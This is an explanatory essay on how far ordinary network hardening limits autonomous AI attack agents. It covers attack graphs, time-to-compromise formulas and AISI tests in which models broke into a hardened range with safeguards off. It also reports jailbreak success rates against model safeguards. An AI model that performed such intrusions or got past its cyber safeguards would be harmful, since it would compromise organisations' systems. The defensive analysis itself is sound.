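# How much ordinary network hardening limits autonomous offensive agents

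## What hardening is and what it would mean for it to limit an agent

Network hardening is the routine work that makes an organisation's computers harder to attack: installing suppliers' fixes, changing unsafe settings, checking logins strictly, giving each account only the permissions its owner needs, and dividing the network so that one compromised machine does not give access to the rest. Two British public bodies seem to disagree about how well it works against attackers that use AI. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security, wrote that best practice can prevent nearly all the attacks of this kind it has seen, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2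 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reported that two OpenAI models, working without human help, had broken into a hardened test network in every run they completed.

Both statements can be true. The NCSC was describing real incidents, in which attackers ran widely available attack software on cheap models and found weaknesses that were neither new nor unusual. Such incidents mostly show what happens to organisations that neglected the basics, not how a well-kept network would stand up to the strongest models. AISI tested that case, but in a simulation with no defenders and with the models' protections against misuse turned off. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report on the NCSC's response, the agency cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. How much ordinary hardening helps against such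 an attacker depends on what counts as ordinary hardening and what counts as limiting the attacker.

### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders seldom start with access to what they want. Their first access gives them a foothold, meaning control of one machine or account inside the network, perhaps through a flaw in an internet-facing system, a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. The foothold is usually of little value in itself, such as a receptionist's laptop. From there they explore to learn which machines exist, what software those machines run and which accounts can reach them. They try to gain privileges by turning an ordinary account into an administrator's, and they use whatever they have collected to move to other machines. They may repeat these steps many times before reaching their goal, which might be copying a customer database or encrypting every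 file and demanding a ransom.

These five stages are enough to show which part of an attack each defence blocks. Practitioners use longer lists, the best known of which is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. An attacker has to get through all five stages along some route, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one stage on every route.

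### Cyber Essentials as the ordinary standard

"Best practice" can mean almost anything, so it helps to use a written standard. Cyber Essentials is the British government's certification scheme for basic security, and the April 2026 edition of its requirements, the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), groups them under five technical controls. The scheme has two levels. For the lower one, according to Counter Terror Business' *Cyber Essentials, a minimum baseline for all businesses*, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside assessor marks it. For the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus, auditors also check that the controls are in place.

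| Control | What the organisation must do, in brief | Stages it mainly obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block unauthenticated incoming connections by default; keep firewall administration pages off the internet unless there is a documented need and extra protection | First access |
| Secure configuration | Remove unneeded accounts and software; change default passwords | First access, exploring |
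| Security update management | Install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days; remove unsupported software | First access, gaining privileges, moving between machines |
| User access control | Give each person only the access the job needs; use a second login check where available, and always for cloud services | First access, gaining privileges, moving between machines |
| Malware protection | Run anti-malware software, or allow only approved programs to run | First access, and any later stage that depends on running hostile software |

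The NCSC illustrates the fourth row with Jody, an employee who opens a malicious attachment while logged in as an administrator. The ransomware inherits Jody's privileges and encrypts the data on the whole network. If Jody had been using an ordinary account, the same mistake would have done far less damage. The control reduces what the attacker gains when Jody opens the attachment, but doesn't stop Jody from opening it.

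Segmentation is not one of the five controls. The document mentions the idea only in connection with a "sub-set", a part of the organisation that a firewall or a VLAN (a way of splitting one physical network into separate virtual ones) cuts off from the rest. An organisation may use a sub-set to define which part of itself it wants certified, or to isolate software that the supplier no longer supports, provided no traffic passes between that software and the internet. A company can therefore hold the certificate and still run a flat network, in which an attacker on the receptionist's laptop can at least try to connect to every other machine. The five controls also don't require anyone to monitor the network for intruders, and the NCSC recommends backups without requiring them. The scheme focuses mainly on preventing first access, and after that relies chiefly on limited privileges and patched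 machines.

The deadline for updates is the most exact part of the standard. An organisation must install an update within 14 days of its release if the supplier describes the flaws it fixes as critical or high risk, if they score 7 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (a severity scale that runs to 10), or if the supplier doesn't indicate their severity. If an update combines serious and trivial fixes, the deadline applies to the whole update. The NCSC strongly recommends installing all other updates within 14 days too. It says a longer wait would be a serious risk and a shorter one may not be practical. The deadline is therefore a compromise with how IT departments work, rather than an estimate of how long attackers need.

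### Known flaws and zero-days

Patching means installing the supplier's fix for a flaw, so it works only when a fix exists. Known flaws are already public and usually have a patch. A zero-day is a flaw the supplier has not yet heard of, so named because the supplier has had no days to fix it. The stated aim of the update control covers only known flaws with available fixes. Installing every patch within an hour does not fix an organisation's zero-days, and neither the organisation nor the supplier knows how many there are.

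Even known flaws can be exploited until the organisation installs a fix. Suppose, with invented dates, that a supplier releases a fix on the 1st of the month, attackers have a working attack by the 3rd, and the organisation installs the fix on the 15th, the last day the standard allows. The organisation is open to attack for twelve days while meeting every requirement. AI makes this gap more dangerous. In an assessment that looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC thought it almost certain that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and noted that system owners were already in a race to fix flaws before attackers used them. In its December advice, as KBY Technologies reports it, the NCSC asks for internet-facing systems to receive patches "within hours (rather than days)", which is much stricter than the certificate requires.

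When a researcher finds a zero-day and the supplier fixes it, it becomes a known flaw that patching can remove, but organisations still have to install the update. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects AI to uncover old hidden flaws so quickly that organisations will face what he calls a "patch wave", according to The Record. Over the long run, that should leave attackers fewer flaws to find. In the meantime, organisations will have more updates to install, and those that fall behind will have more publicly documented flaws than before.

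Hardening can still help against zero-days because it includes more than patching. If the organisation has removed the faulty program or closed it off from the internet, an outside attacker cannot reach the flaw, whether or not anyone knows about it. If the program runs under an account with few privileges, exploiting it gains the attacker little. Secure configuration and access control also deal with weaknesses that no patch can fix, such as default passwords and accounts that belonged to people who have left. New Zealand's NCSC accepts that zero-days may be difficult to prevent or detect and advises organisations to assume that an attacker will get in, which shifts the emphasis of defence towards the later stages of an attack and detecting the intruder.

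### Agents, cyber ranges and tests without safeguards

An AI agent is a model, usually trained on text and code, that someone has connected to tools and given a goal. The UK Defence Journal describes such systems as having access to things like software tools, online accounts and files, and as able to perform sequences of actions with reduced human intervention. In an attack, the agent takes an action, reads the result, decides what to try next and repeats this until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. "Autonomous" means that a person chooses the target and starts the run, but no person picks the steps in between.

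In the November post that Martin reported, the NCSC compared current attack software with human intruders working without it. The software works faster, searches exhaustively, learns at once from its failures, and is cheap to run in large numbers. It is also noisy, so defenders can spot it easily for now, though the agency warned that later versions may be stealthier. The exhaustive searching matters most for hardening, because much everyday security has depended on attackers getting bored. The agency gives the example of a forgotten key that stayed safe for years because nobody happened to look for it, and that an agent now finds in minutes.

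Testers can measure how far an agent gets by running it on a cyber range, a simulated organisation that they may lawfully attack, with machines, accounts and services and a goal somewhere inside. They repeat the run many times and record how often the agent reaches the goal, how long it takes and what the model usage costs. Some tests start the agent outside the network. Others use assumed compromise, starting it with a foothold already in place, and so leave out initial entry, the stage on which Cyber Essentials concentrates. Success in an assumed-compromise test is evidence about privileges, patching and segmentation inside the network, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could have broken in.

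These tests normally run with the developer's cyber safeguards off. OpenAI describes the safeguards on its released models as a mixture of trained refusals, tighter limits on accounts that look risky, and monitoring. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI states that it disabled them and that its results therefore do not reflect performance where they are engaged, as in public deployment. Testing this way is still useful because an agent that declines to attack gets the same score as one that tries and fails, so a test with safeguards on would confuse willingness with ability. Safeguards also sometimes fail. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, which are attempts to get a model to help despite its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still got through. And no developer can block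 an attacker who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. KBY Technologies reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and the NCSC's expectation that they will probably reach comparable cyber ability during 2027. Results without safeguards therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the same model today, but they are a fair guide to what a determined attacker may be able to do fairly soon.

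### Ceiling, price and delay

A hardening measure can limit an agent by restricting what it can reach, increasing the resources it needs to get there, or slowing it down. Evidence for one of these effects is often weak evidence for another.

A ceiling makes the agent's goal unreachable. If a factory keeps the computers that run its furnaces on a network with no connection to the office or the internet, an agent that has taken over every office machine has no path to the furnaces, however clever it is and however long it runs. Ceilings of this kind come from the network's layout and last only as long as that layout is what its owners believe it to be, so an engineer who connects the two networks with a cable for convenience removes the ceiling.

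Inferring a ceiling from repeated failure is much shakier. If an agent fails in all of twelve independent attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as 22% per attempt at the usual 95% confidence level, since an agent with that success rate would fail twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten more times would have about a 92% chance of getting in. A better agent may also succeed where a weaker one could not. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardened network, but its two successors solved it in every completed run, so Sol's failures reflected that model's limits and did not establish a ceiling for other agents.

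Hardening that leaves a route open may still make it more expensive to use. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. For example, if an attempt costs $100 and works one time in five, each success costs $500 on average. A measure that cuts the chance to one in fifty raises that to $5,000. A criminal hoping to extort $2,000 from a small shop would then lose money and go elsewhere, but the increase would matter little to one who is after a bank's customer records. The protection therefore depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and recent costs are low. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost of solving AISI's network as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Those sums cover only model usage. They would hardly deter an attacker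 with a particular victim in mind, but they could still matter to someone attacking ten thousand small firms, which would cost $1.68 million at $168 each.

Hardening delays an agent when the agent can still reach its goal but takes longer. In the same tests, the median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. That difference comes from using a better model on the same network, so it doesn't measure how many hours the hardening added. To measure that, testers would have to run the same agent with and without a given hardening measure.

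A delay protects a network only if the agent needs more time than the defenders take to notice it and shut it out. Suppose an alarm sounds two hours into the attack and the security team isolates the affected machines eight hours later. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run, at 15.4 hours, would fail, but the fastest run that Constantin reports, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would succeed. If the attack and its alarm instead come at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads alarms until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent has 63 hours, which is enough even for the slower model's median run.

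Automated response would shorten the time defenders take to act, but it is not ready to be relied on. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Most organisations can still respond only as fast as their staff can, and a company that has done only what Cyber Essentials requires may have nobody on duty to respond.

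## Attack-graph models: which routes hardening closes

Hardening puts a target out of reach only if it closes every route to it, and even a modest network has more routes than an administrator can trace by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have mapped these routes as attack graphs, which show the steps an attacker could take through a network to reach a target. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) compares 70 named varieties. These models predate today's agents, but they show precisely which routes patching and segmentation each close.

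### Conditions, steps and rules

An attack graph consists of conditions and attack steps. A condition is a fact about the network or the attacker, such as "the web server accepts connections from the internet" or "the attacker controls the web server". An attack step requires certain conditions and produces new ones. To take over a file server, for instance, an attacker needs control of another machine, a connection from that machine to the file server, and an exploitable flaw in the file server's software. The step gives the attacker control of the file server, which the next step may require. A route is a chain of steps from the initial conditions to the one the attacker wants.

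*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) builds attack graphs by adapting a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to list every sequence of steps that ends in the attacker's goal. Each node describes the whole network at one moment, so the graphs become enormous. If an attacker either controls a machine or doesn't, 30 machines allow more than a billion combinations. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried this kind of tool on ten machines with five flaws each. It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million links.

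MulVAL, a tool introduced by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), works from facts and rules instead. Scanners supply facts about each machine, including which programs it runs, with what privileges, and which known flaws they contain. Firewall settings supply the permitted connections. Under one rule, if an attacker can connect to a program with a flaw that outsiders can exploit to gain privileges, the attacker can run code on that machine with the program's privileges. The software applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. It then compares what the attacker can reach with a policy listing who may read or change which data.

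Each conclusion appears only once in the graph, however many routes lead to it, so the calculation stays small. In 2005 an ordinary desktop computer analysed 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds. The saving depends on the assumption that the attacker never loses anything already gained, called monotonicity, which means the order of the steps doesn't matter.

### Patching and segmentation on an invented network

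Suppose a small firm has four machines. Its web server and mail server accept connections from the internet. Both can connect to the file server and the customer database, and the file server can connect to the database too. Each machine runs a different product with a known flaw that gives an attacker control of the machine. The company that made the database software has closed, so no patch for it exists. Assume for now that the firewalls have no flaws.

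An attacker on the internet who wants the database has four routes. Two go through the web server, either straight to the database or via the file server, and two go through the mail server in the same way. The firm can patch every machine but the database. It can also segment the network so that the database accepts connections only from the file server.

| What the firm does | Routes that need only known flaws | Routes that need one zero-day | Routes that need two zero-days |
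|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Segments, patches nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patches web and mail servers | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Patches web, mail and file servers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Patches all three and segments | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Patching removes a step only for attackers who rely on the known flaw. An attacker with a zero-day in the web server can still take that step, so the routes in the third row move to another column instead of disappearing. Segmentation removes a connection, which closes the two direct routes to the database whatever flaws the attacker knows. On its own, it still leaves two routes open to an attacker with no zero-days. Without segmentation, patching the file server doesn't make the easiest route any harder, because an attacker on the web server can skip the file server. The patch starts to matter once segmentation forces every attacker through that machine.

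On an attack graph, the cheapest way for the firm to be safe is the least expensive set of measures that breaks every route at least once. Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, compute such sets by working out which starting conditions a defender has to change. If each measure broke a single link, this would be a standard problem that computers solve quickly, but one patch can remove steps on dozens of machines. Jha and colleagues proved that choosing the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and offered a fast approximate method with a guaranteed limit on how far its answer can be from the best one.

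The invented firm is small enough that the cheapest fix can be found by inspection. If each patch costs £1,000 in staff time and a new database costs £50,000, the cheapest way to break all four routes is to patch the web and mail servers for £2,000. Replacing the database would also break all four. By this standard the firm should stop after those two patches, because no route that relies on known flaws remains for a file server patch or a new firewall rule to close.

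Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users and found four known flaws on the shared workstations. Only one could be exploited from outside. The administrators patched it, and the analysis then showed no remaining policy violations. They left the other three because those were useful only to somebody who already had access to the machines, and fixing them would have meant restarting computers that had been running for months. Patching only one flaw was sound against an attacker limited to known flaws, but an intruder who got in through a zero-day could have used the other three.

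### Counting the zero-days

In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) object that the cheapest-cut approach treats every valid cut as equally good. They measure a network by *k*, the smallest number of distinct zero-days that would let an attacker reach a given asset, and define hardening as anything that raises *k*. A network that an attacker can cross using only known flaws has a *k* of 0. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the firm's *k* is 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The last two measures together raise *k* from 1 to 2, although they count as wasted money under the cheapest-cut approach.

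*k* is the number of distinct zero-days an attacker needs. Using the same flaw on two machines counts as one zero-day. Breaking into a program and then taking over its machine also counts as one if nothing isolates the program from the rest of the machine. In the example that Wang and colleagues use to introduce the idea, two machines run the same remote-login service, and the firewall lets outsiders reach only the first. Neither machine has a known flaw, so a vulnerability scanner would report no problems, yet one zero-day in the login service would open the first machine and then the second. Restricting who may connect to the login service on the first machine raises *k* from 1 to 2.

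Wang and colleagues also count firewalls as software that can have zero-days. An attacker can then restore a connection that segmentation blocks by using a zero-day in the firewall, whereas the table treated the connection as deleted. The firm's *k* stays at 2 if its outer and inner firewalls are different products. If they are the same product, *k* falls to 1, because a single flaw could open both and expose the database, which has a flaw nobody can patch. Only removing every connection makes *k* infinite, which is the formal version of a ceiling. They consider that result of little practical value, and they are right for most assets, such as this database, because staff need access too.

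Their case studies show that sensible-looking changes can achieve nothing or do harm. In one network, replacing three identical web servers with three different products left *k* unchanged, because the shortest route passed through only one of them. In another, a backup server raised *k* from 2 to 3 in one position but lowered it to 1 in another, where it gave attackers a new way to the original. Moving a machine behind an extra firewall lowered *k* by one, because its new neighbours had connections that its old ones lacked. Finding the exact value of *k* is NP-hard, but checking whether a network withstands some small fixed number of zero-days is practical. MulVAL can run a similar check by adding hypothetical flaws and working out which attacks they would allow. With 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, testing every pair of hypothetical flaws took 273 seconds.

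The usual case for a larger *k* is that an attacker is unlikely to have several suitable zero-days at once, since each one stops working when somebody discloses and fixes it. If an attacker finds each zero-day it needs with probability *q*, independently of the others, it finds all *k* on a given route with probability *q* to the power *k*. For illustration, a route that needs two zero-days works 1% of the time at *q* = 0.1 and 64% of the time at *q* = 0.8. Requiring the second zero-day cuts the weaker attacker's chances by 90% but the stronger one's by only 20%. To hold the stronger attacker to 1% or less, the firm would need a *k* of 21.

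A more capable agent has a higher *q*, and agents can already find zero-days. Agents also weaken the argument about disclosure, which is based on an attacker who stockpiles flaws in advance. An agent that looks for a flaw in each product it encounters doesn't need to hold two at once.

### Putting probabilities on the graph

*k* describes only the easiest route, so it doesn't reflect how many routes there are. A Bayesian attack graph accounts for all of them. Each condition has a table giving its probability for every combination of the conditions leading to it, and the calculation runs forward from the attacker's starting point.

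On the firm's fully hardened network with *q* = 0.1, the attacker gets into at least one of the web and mail servers with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. From there it takes the file server 10% of the time, and the database's old flaw then always works. The attacker therefore reaches the database 1.9% of the time, nearly double the 1% for a single route. At *q* = 0.8, the probability is about 77% with both routes and 64% with one. If staff find an intruder on the file server when *q* = 0.1, the probability that the mail server has also been compromised rises from 10% to about 53%, which helps them decide where to look next.

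The probabilities are the hard part to get. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs* (Abraham and Nair, 2015) derives them from scores in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the severity scale that Cyber Essentials also uses, and adjusts them as flaws age. If an attacker faces two flaws that score 10 and 5 for ease of exploitation, the formula gives a two-in-three chance that it tries the first one next. This is not the chance that the attempt works, and in the model the attacker always reaches the goal eventually. A human intruder may well have to choose between the two flaws, but someone running many copies of an agent can try both at once, and then the two-in-three figure means little.

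The assumption of independence is another weak point. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of more than 30 graph-based methods, note that calculating probabilities often requires extra assumptions, such as mutual independence between the basic actions. Wang and colleagues say that the chance of having every necessary zero-day falls exponentially if flaws occur independently, but they choose not to base their metric on any statistical model.

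Independence fails most clearly when every machine runs the same product. If the firm's mail server and file server share an operating system, and the zero-day is in that system, one discovery opens both machines. The probability that the attacker compromises the database then goes back up to *q*, which is 10% for the weak attacker and 80% for the strong one. Many organisations are in this position because buying one product for every machine lowers running costs and makes patching easier.

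Independence can also fail when every product is different, because the same agent searches all of them. If one agent in ten can find a flaw in any product and the other nine find none, each zero-day is found 10% of the time. A network that takes two zero-days to breach is then also breached 10% of the time, rather than the 1% that independence would imply. If skill varies a lot between agents and little between products, extra layers mostly stop agents that would have failed anyway.

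### Where the assumptions meet an agent

All these calculations need a complete inventory. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested how much that matters in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They gave MulVAL vulnerability scan results and the layouts of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines in total, then had two teams of Swedish security specialists attack the organisations for two days using only publicly known tools and flaws. The teams took control of 40 machines, including 34 of the 119 that MulVAL had classed as impossible to take over fully (29%) and 6 of the 80 it had classed as possible (8%).

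The other 74 machines that MulVAL had classed as possible to compromise are weak evidence that it was wrong. The teams attacked some of them without success and found nothing worth trying on others, but failing within two days doesn't show that an attack is impossible. The 34 losses that MulVAL failed to predict are clearer errors. In every case the scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used. Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only 7 of the 34, because MulVAL's rules assumed that attackers who came in over the network gained ordinary privileges, when the real flaws gave them full control. With both errors fixed, the tool predicted all 40 losses. The networks were far more vulnerable than a normal company's, but that should have made prediction easier, since the flaws were old and well documented.

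Under MulVAL's rules, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, so a missing fact can only hide routes. An analyst can show that a network is open with one chain of correct facts, but needs all the facts to show that it is closed or that hardening has produced a ceiling. An agent that searches exhaustively in effect builds its own inventory, and it benefits wherever that inventory is more complete than the firm's. One forgotten, unpatched test server that the internet can reach and that still has permission to connect to the database would lower the invented firm's *k* from 2 to 0. Getting accurate data into the graphs has been a recognised problem since a 2005 review of the field, and Wachter found that the issues the review raised remained partly unresolved in 2023.

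The restriction to known flaws is easier to relax. Both *k* and MulVAL's invented flaws do so, but they add only familiar kinds of flaws in listed products. MulVAL's rules covered 84% of the flaws then on file for one version of Linux, and left out those that only leak or alter information. Wang and colleagues model attacks that arrive over a network connection. Their model can represent how Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, spread through network services. It can represent the worm's spread on USB drives only by assuming in advance that a user will make a mistake. If an agent finds a kind of step that no rule describes, the graph lacks that link, and changing *q* cannot add it.

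Monotonicity, the assumption that intruders keep all the access they gain, exaggerates what they can do, which is the safer error for a defender. Real intruders lose access when, for example, a machine restarts or a password expires. The exaggeration is probably smaller for agents, because an agent can retake a lost machine with little effort by repeating the steps that worked before, where a person might give up. An agent that finds several routes to the same machine is even harder to remove.

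Basic attack graphs contain no defender, but an analyst can add one. Jha and colleagues added an intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm when it recognises suspicious traffic, to their example network. They could then examine which successful attacks would go unnoticed and where to place more sensors. An agent that takes a route missing from the graph may pass no sensor, because the defender placed the sensors along the routes in the graph. If an alarm does sound, a graph without times on its steps cannot show whether anyone responds before the agent reaches the database.

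## Time-to-compromise models: how much delay hardening adds

An attack graph shows which routes lead to a target, but not how long an attacker needs to follow one. To estimate that time, researchers borrowed from reliability engineering, where a manufacturer estimates how long a pump will run because it cannot promise that the pump will never fail. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to computers. Nobody can guarantee that a system is completely secure, so its owner needs an estimate of the losses to expect at a given level of protection. This approach led to a measure called time to compromise, which is how long an attacker needs to reach a stated goal. It is a random quantity with an average and a spread, because two equally good attackers may take very different times on the same machine.

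To see how time to compromise varies, Jonsson and Olovsson collected data from undergraduates at Chalmers University in Sweden who tried to break into a computer system. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), they proposed that an attack has three phases. Successes are rare in the learning phase, when attackers are finding their way around, much more common in the standard phase, and rare again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to come up with something new.

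In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour, however many hours have already passed. If the average time is *A*, the chance of success by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*A*). Later researchers derived an average of about four hours for a pair of amateurs from Jonsson's experiments. At that average, a pair has a 22% chance of succeeding within one hour and a 95% chance within twelve. Hardening that removes all the standard methods pushes attackers into the innovative phase, for which the experiment did not yield a similarly simple rule.

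### McQueen's formula for one machine

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues turned the idea into a formula that an administrator could use. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and needed to estimate how much a set of security improvements had helped CS60, a small industrial control system.

An exploit is a working attack on a particular flaw. The attacker may already have an exploit for one of the machine's known flaws, may have to find or write one, or may have to wait for a new flaw. The expected time is an average of the times for these three cases, weighted by how likely each is:

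*T* = *t*₁*P*₁ + *t*₂(1 − *P*₁)(1 − *u*) + *t*₃*u*(1 − *P*₁)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2005 paper |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Expected time to take over the machine | The result, in days |
| *v* | Known flaws on the machine that would give the attacker the access wanted | Counted on each machine |
| *m* | Exploits the attacker has at hand | 50 to 450, depending on skill |
| *k* | All known flaws in all products | 9,447 |
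| *P*₁ | Chance that an exploit at hand fits the machine | 1 − e^(−*vm*/*k*) |
| *f* | Share of known flaws the attacker could exploit, given time | 0.15 to 1.00, depending on skill |
| *u* | Chance that the attacker can use none of the machine's known flaws | (1 − *f*)^*v*, or 1 if *v* = 0 |
| *t*₁ | Time needed with an exploit at hand | 1 day |
| *t*₂ | Time needed to find or write an exploit | 5.8 days × the expected number of flaws tried |
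| *t*₃ | Time needed when only a new flaw will do | (1/*f* − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days |

The constants come from a mixture of data and guesswork. McQueen and colleagues set *t*₁ to one eight-hour working day, a value they say they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The 5.8 days was the average time in 2004 between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of an exploit for it. The 30.42 days is an estimate of the average time between new flaws in a product, based on operating system data.

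Skill affects the formula only through *m* and *f*. The novice's 50 is the number of exploits on a public website that anyone could use with little effort, and the larger numbers for other attackers are assumptions. To set *f*, the team's expert looked at 20 known flaws and judged that a novice could exploit 3, a beginner 6, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert all 20. The last three columns of the next table give the published times for the most exposed machine in CS60 with 19 relevant known flaws (before the improvements), 11 (afterwards) and none (a hypothetical case).

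| Attacker | *m* | *f* | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 0.15 | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 150 | 0.30 | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 250 | 0.55 | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 450 | 1.00 | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

An expert can exploit any known flaw, so *u* is 0 while any remain. The first flaw tried always works, so *t*₂ is 5.8 days. With 19 flaws, *vm*/*k* is 19 × 450 / 9,447, or 0.905, which makes *P*₁ 0.596. The expected time is 0.596 × 1 + 0.404 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. With 11 flaws, *P*₁ falls to 0.408 and the expected time rises to 3.8 days. Fixing eight of the 19 flaws delays the expert by a little under a day.

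Most of the delay comes from fixing the last flaw. If the administrators had fixed 18 of the 19 flaws, the expert would still have needed only 5.6 days. Fixing the last one raises that to 21.0 days, so the final patch adds 15.4 days, while the first 18 together add 2.6. An organisation that reports having installed 95% of its patches may therefore have gained very little time. In CS60, for example, the improvements cut the number of serious weaknesses that a scanner found across the whole system by 86%, from 154 to 21, but the most exposed machine kept 11 of its flaws.

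Recalculating the table from the constants gives the published times for the top three skill levels to within about 0.2 days. For the novice, the formula gives roughly 34 and 51 days, but the published times are 55.5 and 79.1. McQueen and colleagues also state that the improvements added 13% to 30% to the time, depending on skill, but their novice figures imply 43%.

The last column has a more important problem. The formula subtracts half of the 30.42-day gap between new flaws, on the assumption that an attacker starts, on average, halfway through a gap. That would be right if flaws arrived on a regular schedule, but McQueen and colleagues assume that they arrive at random at a constant rate, so the average wait is the full gap whenever the attacker starts. The expert's time against a fully patched machine should be 36.2 days instead of 21.0. The published model therefore understates how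 much complete patching delays the attackers it describes.

### Adding up the stages of an attack

An intruder usually has to take over several machines, so *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) uses a compromise graph. Its nodes are stages of an attack, and each link gives the expected time to get from one stage to the next. The expected time for a route is the sum of the expected times for its links.

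At the invented firm from the attack graphs, each machine has one known flaw and nobody can patch the database. By the published formula, an expert needs 5.6 days to compromise a machine with one known flaw and 21.0 days to compromise a patched one.

| What the firm does | Machines on the quickest route | Expected time to reach the database |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Web or mail server, database | 11.2 days |
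| Segments, patches nothing | Web or mail server, file server, database | 16.7 days |
| Patches web and mail servers | Web or mail server, database | 26.6 days |
| Patches web, mail and file servers | Web or mail server, database | 26.6 days |
| Patches all three and segments | Web or mail server, file server, database | 47.6 days |

Segmentation adds 5.6 days when the file server is unpatched and 21.0 days when it is patched. Together, segmentation and patching the file server add three weeks, although they were wasted money under the cheapest-cut approach.

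These sums assume that breaking into one machine doesn't help with the next, and McQueen and colleagues list this among the model's drawbacks. If the file server runs the same software as the web server, and the exploit used on the web server works again, compromising the file server takes one day instead of 21. The total for the fully hardened network then drops from 47.6 days to 27.6.

Leversage and Byres base their method on segmentation in both *Comparing Electronic Battlefields* (2007) and *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (2008). They divide a network into attack zones and describe each zone as a set of states an attacker can be in. They take the pattern of movement between states from biologists' models of how predators hunt. A Markov chain, in which the chance of each next move depends only on the current state, then identifies the strategies attackers are most likely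 to follow. An algorithm estimates the time spent in each state under those strategies and gives a range for the mean time to compromise.

Leversage and Byres intend the result for comparing options. They advise choosing the measure with the lowest cost per unit of time to compromise, among those whose time to compromise exceeds a benchmark. For example, suppose one firewall plan costs £2,000 and gives a mean of 8 days, and another costs £6,000 and gives 12 days. The first plan costs £250 per day and the second £500, but a firm whose benchmark is 10 days has to buy the second. The sensible benchmark is the time the firm needs to find an intruder and shut it out, so a time to compromise is of little use until the firm has measured how long its own response takes.

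### Which inputs an agent changes

The formula has no place for an attacker that is not human, but most of its inputs have an obvious counterpart in an agent:

- **Exploits at hand (*m*).** An agent can draw on a large body of published work from the start and has less need of a learning phase. More exploits raise *P*₁, although the formula limits the effect. Because it scatters exploits at random across flaws, even an attacker with 9,447 of them has only a 63% chance of being ready for a given single flaw.
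- **Hours worked per day.** McQueen's one day stands for eight hours of work. An agent that needs the same eight hours finishes in a third of a day, and it also works through weekends.
- **Parallel attempts.** The formula has attackers try known flaws one after another, and a novice facing 19 flaws tries about five before one works. Copies of an agent can try them all at once. If times are exponential and the copies are independent, ten copies cut the average time to the first success to a tenth.
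- **The cost of a retry.** The formula gives a novice 193 days against a fully patched machine and assumes that the novice keeps going throughout. Few would, but an agent stops only when its budget runs out.

Copies of one model running in parallel are likely to share blind spots, so if one cannot get past a step, the others may fail there too. They also make more noise than a single copy, which helps defenders notice them.

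Agents also give unskilled attackers access to skill. In the table, a novice needs 55.5 days to compromise the original CS60 machine and an expert needs 2.9. A novice who rents an agent with an expert's ability moves to the expert's row, even though the network hasn't changed. Full patching adds 138 days for the novice but only 18 for the expert, so agents reduce the delay most for the attackers that hardening used to slow most.

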